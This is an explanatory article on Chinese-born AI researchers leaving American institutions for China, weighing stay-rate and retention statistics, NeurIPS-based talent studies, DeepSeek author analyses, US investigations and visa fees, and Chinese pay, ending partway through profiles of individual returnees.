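# Chinese-Born AI Researchers Leaving the United States for China

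## Chinese researchers in American AI and three views of their return

Reverse brain drain is the return of skilled emigrants to the country they came from. Since 2024, journalists and think tanks have applied the term to Chinese-born artificial intelligence (AI) researchers who leave American universities and companies for jobs in China. Few have made the move, though some of them are famous in the field. A much larger number of Chinese researchers now build their whole careers in China and never work in the United States. News reports often treat the two groups as one.

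American AI has long relied on people educated in China. Among leading researchers working at US institutions in 2019, 31 percent had taken their first degree in the United States and 27 percent in China, according to Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2023) found that the two groups together made up 75 percent in 2022, up from 58 percent in 2019. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang report in *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026) that the Chinese-educated share had risen another four percentage points by 2025.

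Company staff lists provide thinner evidence of the same pattern. *The Economist* found that 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university, and half the people on a leaked list of the first members of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. Both figures come second-hand from *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 of an essay by Ma in *The Washington Post*.

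### From a Chinese first degree to an American job

Chinese AI researchers in the United States usually took a first degree at a Chinese university such as Tsinghua or Peking, then an American doctorate, then a job at an American university or company. Between 2015 and 2017, US universities awarded about 2,030 computer science doctorates a year, 477 of them (24 percent) to Chinese students and 725 to domestic students, according to *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Foreigners of all nationalities earned 59 percent of AI-relevant US doctorates in 2022, according to the *AI Talent Report* by the Biden White House's Council of Economic Advisers, which includes degrees useful for chipmaking as well as for software.

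Some Chinese researchers reached American AI by other routes. Kaiming He earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate in Hong Kong. At Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, he did the work on very deep neural networks that underlies most of today's generative models. He is now a tenured professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to 凤凰网.

Until quite recently, China was the country worried about brain drain. Nearly 1,000 authors with first degrees from China had papers at a leading AI conference in 2018, about ten times as many as in 2009, and roughly three-quarters of them worked outside China. 85 percent of those abroad were in the United States, according to MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem*.

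Most Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates stayed. The standard measure is the stay rate, the share of foreign doctoral graduates of US universities still in the country some years later. More than nine in ten Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still there five years later, according to *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions (SCCEI). The most recent official figure is 83 percent, from *Most U.S.-Trained Science and Engineering Doctorate Recipients on Temporary Visas Remain* (2025) by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency that surveys doctoral graduates. About 13,150 of the 15,800 Chinese graduates of 2017 to 2019 lived in the United States in 2023.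 The average stay rate for all nationalities was 73 percent.

The fall in the stay rate from over 90 percent to 83 percent means that the share of graduates leaving rose from fewer than one in ten to about one in six. Some of the change may be an artefact, since NCSES switched data sources during the period and warns in *Stay rates for U.S. S&E doctoral degree recipients with temporary visas* that estimates from before 2011 may not be comparable with later ones. The 83 percent figure also covers every science and engineering field, counts Hong Kong as part of China, and describes people who graduated before the pandemic. It does not reflect anything that happened after 2023.

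Chinese computer science graduates may be more likely to stay in the United States than Chinese graduates in other fields. Zwetsloot and colleagues used a survey that asks new graduates where they intend to live in the following year. Across all the fields they covered, the share of Chinese graduates planning to stay fell from 95 percent in 2000–2005 to 87 percent in 2012–2017, but in computer science it was still close to 95 percent in 2016–2017. In 2020, when many people already believed that a "reverse brain drain" was under way, they reported little evidence for it.

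A five-year stay rate may also overstate how many graduates stay permanently. NCSES's *Temporary visa holders receiving S&E doctorates in 2015–17 and 2010–12* (2024) reports that, among foreign graduates in computer and mathematical sciences, 79 percent of those about five years past the doctorate were still in the United States in 2021, compared with 63 percent of those about ten years past it. The figures cover graduates of all nationalities, and they compare two different sets of graduates, so the gap does not prove that people leave over time.

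### Who counts as Chinese, and as a top researcher

No government keeps a register of AI researchers, so most studies of their movements draw their samples from a conference. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, is a leading annual meeting in machine learning, where conference papers largely fill the role that journal articles have in other fields. Its reviewers accepted 21.6 percent of submissions in 2019 and 25.6 percent in 2022. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, used the accepted authors as a proxy for roughly the top fifth of researchers, recorded where they had studied and where they worked, and called the result the Global AI Talent Tracker. Ma and Yang have since continued the series at Carnegie China.

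The method is appealing because anyone can repeat it, and the series now has three editions, for 2019, 2022 and 2025. Its weakness is that the conference has grown, from 1,428 accepted papers in 2019 to 5,823 in 2025, when the papers had 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang still call those authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, a label that is hard to reconcile with such a large group. The sample also misses engineers at the big AI companies who publish nothing, including many who build the strongest models. The method assigns authors to countries by institution, so a Chinese doctoral student at an American university counts as part of the American workforce well before deciding whether to stay.

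Because conference papers do not list birthplaces, the tracker calls a researcher "Chinese-origin" if he or she took an undergraduate degree in China, which Sheehan and Zhuang describe as a "rough proxy" for country of origin. This misclassifies some people. Fei-Fei Li, one of the best-known AI scientists in America, grew up in Sichuan but would count as American because she took her first degree at Princeton, while a foreigner who took a first degree in Beijing would count as Chinese. The first kind of error is probably more common. People who leave China at eighteen have a head start on an American career, so leaving them out makes China look better at keeping its talent than a count by birthplace would.

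Other studies define the group differently. The working paper behind the SCCEI brief, which covers chemistry, physics and the life sciences, identifies Chinese scientists by their names. That method includes people like Li, but also scientists born in Singapore or California. The paper counts scientists as returnees when their affiliation moves from overseas to China, even if they were born in America and so aren't returning. The official stay rates are based on visa and nationality. Estimates from these studies therefore can't be compared directly.

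### Retention rates and stay rates

Most of the confusion comes from two percentages, the retention rate and the stay rate. A retention rate is the share of researchers from a country who work there. China's covers everyone with a Chinese first degree, including the many who never applied to go abroad. Carnegie Endowment figures show it rising from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025, against 89 percent for the United States. A stay rate, such as the 83 percent above, is measured only among people who have already come to America and finished a doctorate.

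China's retention rate can rise while the American stay rate remains the same. Suppose that of 100 leading researchers with first degrees from China, 50 go to the United States for a doctorate, 45 of them stay there and five return. The American stay rate is 90 percent, and China's retention rate is 55 percent, counting the 50 who never left and the five who came back. Some years later, only 30 of the next 100 go to the United States, where 27 stay and three return. The stay rate is still 90 percent, but China's retention rate has risen to 73 percent, even though fewer people returned. Retention in China can therefore rise whether departures from the United States are growing, shrinking or absent.

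### Three views

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, think the United States is training researchers and then losing them. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston 2025) traces the careers of the people who wrote the papers of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model rattled American markets in January 2025. About a quarter had at some point been affiliated with a US institution, and most of those had gone back to China, in what the two call "a one-way knowledge transfer". On this account, American universities have become stepping stones, and export controls on chips can't stop the loss because the knowledge is in people's heads. A June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution divides the problem into "retention", meaning that American institutions train researchers who leave, and "independence", meaning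 that China now produces leading researchers who never pass through America.

A study that begins with the staff of a Chinese company leaves out their classmates who went to Google, so it can show what returnees are capable of, but not how common they are.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute gives a reason for the same worry that would apply even if few researchers left. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lee says that researchers take tacit knowledge with them, the know-how that people learn by working together and that no paper contains, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. Yisu Zhou of Duke Kunshan University, an American-Chinese joint venture near Shanghai, told the same magazine that science policy in Donald Trump's second term had accelerated the exodus and called the result "a gift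 to the Chinese ambition" to lead in science and technology. Simon (2026) makes a broader argument in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, a brief for the Quincy Institute. Simon argues that America's edge has been its openness, meaning its capacity to attract foreign talent, keep it and put it to use, and that recent policy has narrowed that openness in the name of competing with China.

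Sheehan and Zhuang doubt that there is an exodus from American AI. They followed up 100 Chinese researchers who had been in the United States in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions. But they take seriously the loss of the ten who went to China, most of whom they describe as "very high-impact". One is Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. They see the danger, though, in talented undergraduates in China no longer leaving for the United States. Sheehan explains in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* that five or ten years ago a researcher who wanted to do the best work had to come to America, and now there are many places in China to do it.

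This reading explains how Chinese institutions can gain ground so quickly while most Chinese researchers in America stay where they are. It also implies that the loss is slow and easy to miss, since a student who never applies leaves no vacancy. Ma and Yang agree with much of it. They find more Chinese researchers staying in China and cite a booming job market there and tighter American visa rules, but they also stress that the United States still attracts those who do move. Sheehan and Zhuang concede that their own evidence of waning arrivals is limited. Their view is also closer to the first camp's than the headlines suggest. The "independence" that worries Zegart and Johnston is much the same development, and Lee thinks the shrinking pipeline "may ultimately be larger than the departures".

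*From Ph.D. to PLA* (2025), by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, argues that the mistake was to train many of these people at all. China's policy of military-civil fusion deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military research, so the committee argues that a civilian laboratory in China may pass on whatever a returning student has learned to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Universities reply that their federally funded work is "fundamental" research, meant for open publication. The committee answers that students gain less from published papers than from the tacit knowledge Lee describes, which they acquire through raw data, shared laboratories, failed and repeated experiments, and early sight of where a field is going.

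The committee cites a precedent from the 1950s, when China sent tens of thousands of students and technicians to the Soviet Union. Many of them later became core contributors to China's nuclear and satellite programmes. The committee also objects that federal grants or contracts paid 402 Chinese graduate students at one American university, and it regards every such post as a possible opportunity denied to an American. It accepts that foreign students strengthen American innovation, "but only when accompanied by clear, enforceable guardrails", and says that academic exchange must not harm national security.

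The committee's evidence is strongest on enrolment. All six universities it questioned had students from Chinese universities with close military ties. But this doesn't show how many of those students return to China, and where they studied before doesn't prove what they will do later. If most of them stay in America, as official stay rates suggest Chinese doctoral graduates do, their training has mainly served American laboratories. The committee would reply that in a sensitive field, even a few who return are enough to do harm.

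The disagreement is about how many researchers leave, why they leave, and what the United States loses when they do. Zegart and Johnston see a failure to retain people, while Sheehan and Zhuang see few leaving and fewer arriving. To explain the departures, Zhou points to decisions made in Washington, Sheehan to the rise of Chinese laboratories, and the House committee to a strategy directed from Beijing. Lee and the committee fear losing the same know-how, but the committee would admit fewer Chinese researchers to protect it, while Lee thinks having fewer of them may be the greater loss.

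## How many leave, and how many never come

The Global AI Talent Tracker is the only study that has followed researchers with papers at one AI conference over several years, and most claims about which country is gaining researchers are based on it. Between its first and latest editions, the share of leading researchers working in China rose from 11 percent to 41 percent and the share working in the United States fell from 59 percent to 34 percent, but departures from the United States explain very little of that change.

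### The tracker's three editions

The 2019 figures below come mostly from Sheehan and Zhuang, and the later ones from Sheehan and Zhuang, MacroPolo, and Ma and Yang's study for the Carnegie Endowment. A range means the sources differ.

| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,823 |
| First degree from China | 29% | 46–47% | 57% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
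| Working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| China's retention rate | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The conference more than doubled in size between 2022 and 2025, so the number of researchers in America could have grown even as the American share fell. If the number of authors grew as fast as the number of papers, American institutions had roughly 60 percent more authors in 2025 than in 2022.

The 2019 edition sampled 675 researchers, and the 2022 edition also used a fairly small random sample. For 2025, Ma and Yang traced 10,280 people, about 40 percent of all the authors. According to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026), they took the data from OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions, where researchers enter their own career histories. AI coding tools processed the entries and people checked the results. A sample that large leaves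 little room for chance error, but it includes only authors with full career histories. If researchers in one country fill in their profiles more diligently than those in another, a bigger sample won't correct the resulting bias.

The Economist's *China is winning the AI talent race* (2026) separately applied MacroPolo's method to a random sample of 600 papers from the same conference, with almost 4,000 authors. It found that 37 percent of them were in Chinese organisations and 32 percent in American ones, and that the Chinese retention rate was 68 percent. Only 51 percent had a first degree from China, compared with 57 percent in Carnegie's count. The exact shares are therefore uncertain by several points, but both counts put China ahead.

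The 2022 baseline is less certain. Sheehan and Zhuang put the American share at 42 percent, while Ma and Yang put it at 46 percent. The share therefore fell by eight points from the first figure or twelve from the second. The reason for the gap is unclear. Leaving out authors with no known employer would raise both countries' shares, but Ma and Yang give a higher American share and a slightly lower Chinese one.

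The Economist warns that NeurIPS may not represent the field, because Chinese scientists often need conference papers to win promotion and Chinese companies favour open publication, while America's leading researchers increasingly work in secretive laboratories. These differences would lower the American share, though the magazine doesn't estimate by how much. If Carnegie's shares hold for all 25,677 authors, China's lead is about 1,650 people. That is about three and a half times the number of contributors the magazine counted for OpenAI's GPT-5 (483, including some in marketing and design). Secrecy at a few large American laboratories could plausibly hide that many researchers, but it is much less likely to explain the whole shift since 2019, when China's share was 11 percent.

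Secrecy can distort the retention rate as well. A Tsinghua graduate who joins OpenAI and stops publishing drops out of the sample, while classmates at Chinese universities stay in it. This raises China's measured retention rate even though nobody has moved.

### Where China's gain came from

China's share of the world's top researchers depends on how many of them it educates and how many of those it keeps. Multiplying the two gives the share who both studied and work in China:

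- 2022: 0.46 × 0.57 = 26 percent
- 2025: 0.57 × 0.69 = 39 percent

The published totals, 27 and 41 percent, are slightly higher because they include people with foreign first degrees who work in China.

The product of the Chinese-educated share and the retention rate rose by 13 points. It would have risen by about six points if the share had grown while retention stayed at 57 percent, and by between five and six if only retention had changed. The remaining point or so comes from the two growing together. So about half of China's gain since 2022 reflects a larger share of Chinese-educated authors at the conference, not researchers leaving the United States. China awarded about 1.7 million bachelor's degrees in science and engineering in 2020, against 500,000 in the United States, according to 凤凰网.

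The other half comes from higher retention. Carnegie's published rates don't separate returnees from people who never left, but The Economist's figures allow a rough separation. Among Chinese authors with graduate degrees from abroad, 12 percent were back in China in 2019 and 28 percent in 2025. This is the best evidence that returning has become more common, though it covers people who studied in any foreign country. These figures too will overstate return if those who stayed in America have stopped publishing.

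By 2025, about three-fifths of Chinese graduates in the magazine's sample had continued their studies in China. At most 40 of every 100 therefore took a graduate degree abroad, and if 28 percent of those came back, about 11 were returnees. About 68 of every 100 worked in China, so roughly 57 of those 68 had done all their studying there. The share working in China was only about a third in 2019, so it rose by roughly 35 points in six years. Returnees can account for at most 11 of those points, and fewer after subtracting the people who were already back in 2019. This estimate leaves out anyone who went abroad only to work, but there would have to be a great many of them to change the result much.

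Researchers from other countries have also become less mobile. MacroPolo found that 42 percent of top researchers worked outside their home country in 2022, down 13 percentage points from 2019. Nearly all the Indian researchers in the 2019 edition had gone abroad, but a fifth of those in the 2022 edition were working in India. The pandemic came between the two editions and may have kept some people at home, but China's retention rate kept rising afterward.

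### The 30-to-1 ratio

Ma and Yang report that talent still flows mostly one way. They put the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States to US-origin researchers working in China at 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. The ratio is based on where people are now, regardless of when they arrived.

The ratio leaves out a returnee with a first degree from Tsinghua, because that person is neither in the United States nor of US origin. Several newspapers nevertheless reported it as a count of journeys. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) described one person making "the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in America. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) went further and described one researcher moving from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers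 working in America. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that returnees are outnumbered thirty to one.

Some of the researchers in China classified as American may be returnees, since someone born in Shanghai who earned a first degree at Berkeley counts as American.

The fall from 46 to 30 deserves little weight, because very few US-origin researchers work in China and the 2022 sample was small. In a sample the size of the 2019 one, a ratio of 46 to 1 would depend on two or three US-origin researchers in China, and one more or fewer would change the ratio a lot.

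Carnegie's figures for net gains are also easy to misread, because they appear to reflect moves made over whole careers, not in a single year. Ma and Yang report that the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. Each figure appears to be the number of researchers who work in a country minus the number who took a first degree there. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, 40.6 percent of the sample, or about 4,170 people, worked in China. Some 57 percent, or about 5,860, took their first degree there. The difference is close to 1,700, near the reported loss, and the same subtraction for the United States gives a gain of nearly 2,200. China can have the most top researchers and still be the largest exporter of them because it educates so many.

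It is uncertain whether American institutions have come to depend more on Chinese graduates. KrASIA reports that 38 percent of these institutions' researchers in 2022 were educated in China, so the four-point rise that Carnegie reports would bring the share to about 42 percent by 2025. The Economist found only about 35 percent in 2025, which would be a small fall but does not look like an exodus.

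### What happened to 100 researchers

Each edition of the tracker samples different people, so it can't show directly whether anyone left. Sheehan and Zhuang could see departures directly because they followed up on 100 researchers from the 2019 edition. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were in China, and three were in other countries.

Many of the 87 had changed jobs without leaving the country. By 2025, 41 worked for American companies, more than half of them at the seven largest technology firms. Another 40 were professors, and six were still doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. Of the ten in China, five had become professors at leading universities, two had founded companies and two had senior jobs at large technology companies. Sheehan told KrASIA that America's success at keeping these people was "honestly quite surprising".

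This is the most direct evidence on the question, and because it follows named individuals, it doesn't lose track of those who stop publishing. But it covers only 100 people, ten of whom returned, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent. The study also leaves out everyone who had already gone home by 2019, anything that happened in 2026, and everyone who arrived after 2019, who may behave differently. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30 percent of the AI researchers in their circle return to China, but one student's acquaintances are not a representative sample.

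Six years may also be too short to see who returns. Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, a small project that uses OpenReview profiles, suggests that people tend to return seven to ten years after their doctorates. If so, many of the students in the 2019 sample had not yet reached the usual time to return by 2025, and the count of ten could rise. The project's 2025 doctoral cohort is nine times the size of its 2015 cohort, so most Chinese researchers now abroad are also at an early stage. A low return rate today therefore doesn't show what they will do in the 2030s.

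The follow-up allows a guess at the number who return each year. If Carnegie's shares hold for the whole conference, about 8,800 authors at NeurIPS in 2025 worked at American institutions, and between 3,100 and 3,700 of them had first degrees from China. Losing 10 percent of that group over six years would mean 50 or 60 returns a year. With the margin of error, the range is about 25 to 110 a year.

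The United States loses far more Chinese-born researchers because they never come than because they leave. If China's retention rate had stayed at its 2022 level, about 1,750 fewer of the 2025 authors would have been working in China. Three years of returns from the United States would account for about 330 of them, even at the top of the range. Both numbers are rough and leave out people returning from Europe or Singapore, but the gap between them would remain even if they were off by a good deal.

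### DeepSeek's authors

Studies of DeepSeek seem to show the opposite of Sheehan and Zhuang's result. The Hoover Institution (2026) update covers the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Among those who had been abroad, 70.3 percent were now in China. Thirteen had spent five or more years in the United States, and most of them had also returned to China.

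The first of these findings shows that a leading AI company can draw most of its researchers from people who never left China. The Economist reports that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree.

The 70 percent covers only people who wrote papers for a Chinese company, so it does not measure how many Chinese researchers return from America. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America, 900 stay and 100 go home. Twenty of the returnees join a company like DeepSeek, and five of those who stayed co-author its papers through a collaboration or an old internship. Anyone studying the company's authors would find 25 people with American training, 20 of them back in China, and report that 80 percent had returned, when the true figure is 10 percent. A study of OpenAI's authors would find hardly any returnees and understate the rate.

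American training was also brief for most of this group. In the original 2025 study, Zegart and Johnston found 49 authors who had an American affiliation at some point, 31 of them for just one year. Many of these 31 may have been visiting students or interns who always planned to go home. Only nine had stayed for five years or more, and three of them were still in America.

Some of the underlying records look doubtful. Zegart and Johnston took career histories from OpenAlex, an online catalogue of research, and the current American employers they list for DeepSeek's authors include a children's hospital in Boston and a biotechnology company, which are odd places to find people who write papers on language models. Some authors appear only as an initial and a common surname, such as "B. Zhang", so the catalogue may have merged a few of them with namesakes. The credits for DeepSeek's V3 model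 also include 30 people who labelled data and 17 in business and compliance, so not everyone on the papers was an AI researcher. The American group has only 49 people, so a few mistakes would matter.

### Counts in the press

News organisations have also compiled lists of departures, of which CNN's is the best known. *In the race to attract the world’s smartest minds, China is gaining*, by McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, found at least 85 scientists who had left jobs in the United States for full-time posts at Chinese research institutions since the start of 2024, more than half of them in 2025. The list includes a nuclear physicist, a neurobiologist and several mathematicians, but only "over half a dozen" AI experts. McCarthy and colleagues also note that some of the later moves must have been under way before Trump returned to office.

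South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) reports that dozens moved to China in the first half of 2026. Its examples include Ling Haibin, who created an early plant-identification app, and Liang Jie, a computer vision specialist, but most work in other fields. One of them, the Nobel-winning chemist Omar Yaghi, was born in Jordan, so his move to Tsinghua to run an AI-driven research centre isn't reverse brain drain.

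These lists record only moves that somebody thought worth announcing, so they miss nearly everyone else who left. The official figures in the previous section imply that about 2,650 of the Chinese scientists and engineers who earned American doctorates between 2017 and 2019 had left the United States by 2023, though not all for China. Almost none of them made the news. A longer list may mean that more people are leaving, or only that Chinese universities publicise their recruits better and reporters have started looking for them. The lists also can't give a rate, because they don't count the people who stayed or those who moved the other way.

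There is no list of the people who never came, and the closest record is the number who applied. International applications to American doctoral programmes for 2026–27 fell by 21 percent, according to *全世界的年轻人，想去哪里做研究？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. That figure covers every nationality and subject, so the drop among Chinese computer scientists could be larger or smaller. It may also have little effect on how many students arrive, because a department that rejects most of its applicants can lose a fifth of them and still fill every place. The effect on AI depends on whether the strongest candidates are among those who stopped applying.

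Some applicants were admitted and then lost their places. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers from more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document its researchers' ties to institutions in China. Purdue alone withdrew more offers than there are people on CNN's list of departures.

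## Why researchers go back

American investigations and visa rules have given Chinese-born researchers reasons to leave the United States, but the number returning to China was rising steadily before most of those measures existed. Several of the best-known AI returnees also left for the chance to run a company or a large research team. US pressure probably does more to keep researchers from coming than to make those already in the country leave, because most of the visa rules apply to people trying to enter.

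### Investigations of scientists

The US Justice Department launched the China Initiative in 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that in practice the initiative mostly pursued university scientists of Chinese origin, often for failing to tell federal funders about links to Chinese institutions. The paper counts about 150 academics under open investigation and two dozen facing criminal charges. The best-known was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group broke up. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later. Alabama Public Radio (2024) reported that about 90 percent of the initiative's more than 70 prosecutions involved ethnic Chinese people, and that only about a quarter of the defendants were convicted.

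The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, spent six years investigating grant holders who had not reported foreign ties. Its then director, Monica Bertagnolli, later conceded that government action had created "a difficult climate" for Asian researchers, according to *Pandora's Box*, a commentary on politics in health research. Most of the 12 scientists interviewed for *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* said the inquiries had harmed their work, and two had lost NIH funding for several years. Few AI researchers depend on NIH money, so in their field the inquiries mattered mainly as a warning about working with Chinese colleagues.

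The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, then head of its national security division, said the initiative was "not the right approach", WFDD (2022) reported. The FBI still had more than 2,000 China-related cases in early 2024. In September 2025 a House committee approved instructions to restore the programme, but lawmakers removed them from the final spending bill, according to Asian Americans Advancing Justice's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative*.

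Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Some 61 percent had thought about leaving the country, and 72 percent felt unsafe working as academics. These figures are probably too high. The Asian American Scholar Forum, a group formed in response to Chen's arrest, distributed the questionnaire through its members and 11 Chinese-American professional associations, so people affected by the China Initiative were more likely to answer. Respondents also knew the survey's purpose, and Xie and colleagues warn that both biases exaggerate the harm. Chen was also still facing charges when the survey opened.

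The survey measured how many researchers had thought about leaving for any country, not how many had left or gone to China. It also left out company laboratories, where many Chinese AI researchers work. Among respondents, 89 percent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

Fear of legal trouble may also push researchers out more slowly, by discouraging them from applying for federal grants. Among surveyed researchers who had held such grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more, and engineers and computer scientists were especially likely to want this. Most of those avoiding grants feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form. Professors who give up federal money have less reason to stay at American universities, even if they are never investigated.

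The same study tracked moves to China through the affiliations on scientific papers, so its data can be used to check whether returns sped up after 2018. In engineering and computer science, Xie and colleagues counted 77 scientists with Chinese surnames moving from the United States to China in 2010, 175 in 2017 and 298 in 2021. The number grew by about 12 percent a year up to 2017. At that rate, it would have reached about 280 in 2021 without the China Initiative. If it had instead kept rising by its earlier average of 14 people a year, it would have reached 231. The initiative might therefore explain roughly 20 to 70 of the 298 returns. The true effect could be larger, because papers appear well after a move and some people who left because of the initiative would not yet show up in the data.

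*Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the published version of the study, gives a larger figure, a 75 percent rise in departures after 2018, but this covers scientists in all fields who left for any country. About 430 of the 900 scientists who left in 2010 went to China, compared with about 1,760 of the 2,621 who left in 2021. That is a fourfold increase, while the number going elsewhere nearly doubled. Fear of prosecution in the United States is a reason to leave, but it doesn't explain why a scientist would choose China over another country.

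### Visa rules

Proclamation 10043, which Trump signed in May 2020, bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to institutions that support China's military-civil fusion policy. It exempts undergraduates. The order lasts until a president ends it, and Joe Biden left it in place. It mainly blocks new arrivals, but it can also keep out students who go home for a visit and need a new visa to return.

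Secretary of State Marco Rubio went further in May 2025, promising to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with Communist Party connections or in "critical fields". But in June Trump said Chinese students were welcome, and in August he spoke of admitting 600,000, more than twice the number then enrolled. Rubio's promise may still have deterred applicants, because a doctorate takes five years or more and they can't know which policy will apply when they finish.

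Graduates who want to stay and work usually need an H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled foreign employees. In September 2025 Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker, with some exceptions. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the fee applied mainly to people outside the country. It therefore did not affect most Chinese AI researchers, who usually move into American jobs from American doctoral programmes.

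The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a $103,265 fee on every petition that counts towards the annual limit on new H-1B visas. The fee would apply to Chinese-born AI researchers hired under that limit, including those with advanced American degrees. The department calculated the amount by dividing $8.78 billion in immigration costs by 85,000 expected petitions. Universities would not pay the fee because they are outside the limit, according to Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026).

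| | $100,000 fee, 2025 | $103,265 fee, proposed 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company hires someone from abroad | Yes | Yes |
| Company hires a new graduate already in the US | Generally no | Yes |
| University hires someone from abroad | Yes | No |
| Employer renews an existing visa | No | No |

Courts have disagreed about the $100,000 fee. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it in a case brought by the US Chamber of Commerce. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts sided with 20 states and struck it down as an unlawful tax. An appeals court refused to suspend that ruling (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026), and in August the government was not enforcing the fee. In September, while both cases were on appeal, Trump extended the order for another year (Pavithran, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, 2026). The $103,265 fee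 was still a proposal in late September.

Employers would pay the new fee, so its effect depends on who is hiring. It would matter little to a laboratory that pays its researchers millions of dollars, but a start-up might pass over a new graduate who needs a visa. Neither fee can explain returns before September 2025.

### Pay and research posts in China

Chinese institutions have attracted scientists with fast-growing research budgets, prestige, good pay and capable collaborators, according to Xie and colleagues. The Chinese government has also recruited abroad for years. Its Thousand Talents Plan, launched in 2008, offered senior scientists a one-off payment of 1 million yuan (about $140,000) on top of research funding, and local governments often added housing or money. American investigators later looked into links to such programmes, so the recruitment led to some of the pressure on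 Chinese scientists in the United States.

Companies are now competing for AI researchers too. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has offered its AI team special stock options to stop people leaving, and a Chinese robotics start-up advertised an $18 million salary for a chief scientist, according to Semafor.

Accounts conflict on how Chinese pay compares with American pay. Some headhunters say the best Chinese offers beat Silicon Valley after tax and living costs, while other estimates put American packages at two or three times the size of Chinese ones. Both could be true, since the headhunters are describing exceptional offers and the other estimates may reflect more typical ones. An $18 million post for one chief scientist is a poor guide to what the rest of the laboratory earns.

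Tax explains part of the difference, but only in some cities. Someone paid $2 million in California keeps roughly $1 million. A $1 million salary in Beijing would leave a bit under $600,000, because China's top rate of income tax is 45 percent. But Shenzhen and several neighbouring cities refund tax above 15 percent, up to a cap, to some recruits from abroad, mostly people with foreign citizenship or permanent residence. With the refund, the same salary in Shenzhen would leave about $850,000, and lower living costs might make up the rest. If the American job paid three times as much as the Chinese one, a large gap would remain even with the refund. Tencent is based in Shenzhen, but ByteDance and Moonshot are in Beijing, so many leading AI jobs in China have to pay unusually well or attract people for reasons other than money.

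Researchers may return partly for a senior research post. Chinese companies now build competitive models and can offer a returnee from a large American laboratory the chance to lead a team or set its direction.

### Four researchers who returned

Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot AI, finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2019, about two years faster than usual. Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have taken a postdoctoral post at Stanford or MIT, according to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026). He went back to China instead. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, later recalled Yang saying that he would always regret not trying to start a company. Accounts of when Yang returned differ, perhaps because Moonshot wasn't founded until 2023, but The Straits Times places his return in 2019, before Proclamation 10043 and long before the H-1B fees. American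 immigration rules could still have influenced him, since founding a company is harder for someone whose work visa depends on an employer.

Song-Chun Zhu's return looks more like a response to American pressure, although the post he took in China could have attracted him anyway. Zhu ran a computer vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, and announced in 2019 that he intended to return to China. He became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Xie and colleagues cite his case as part of an "exodus". An article that spread on Chinese social media thanked Trump and the China Initiative for sending back scientists like him, but it gives its writer's view, not Zhu's reasons.

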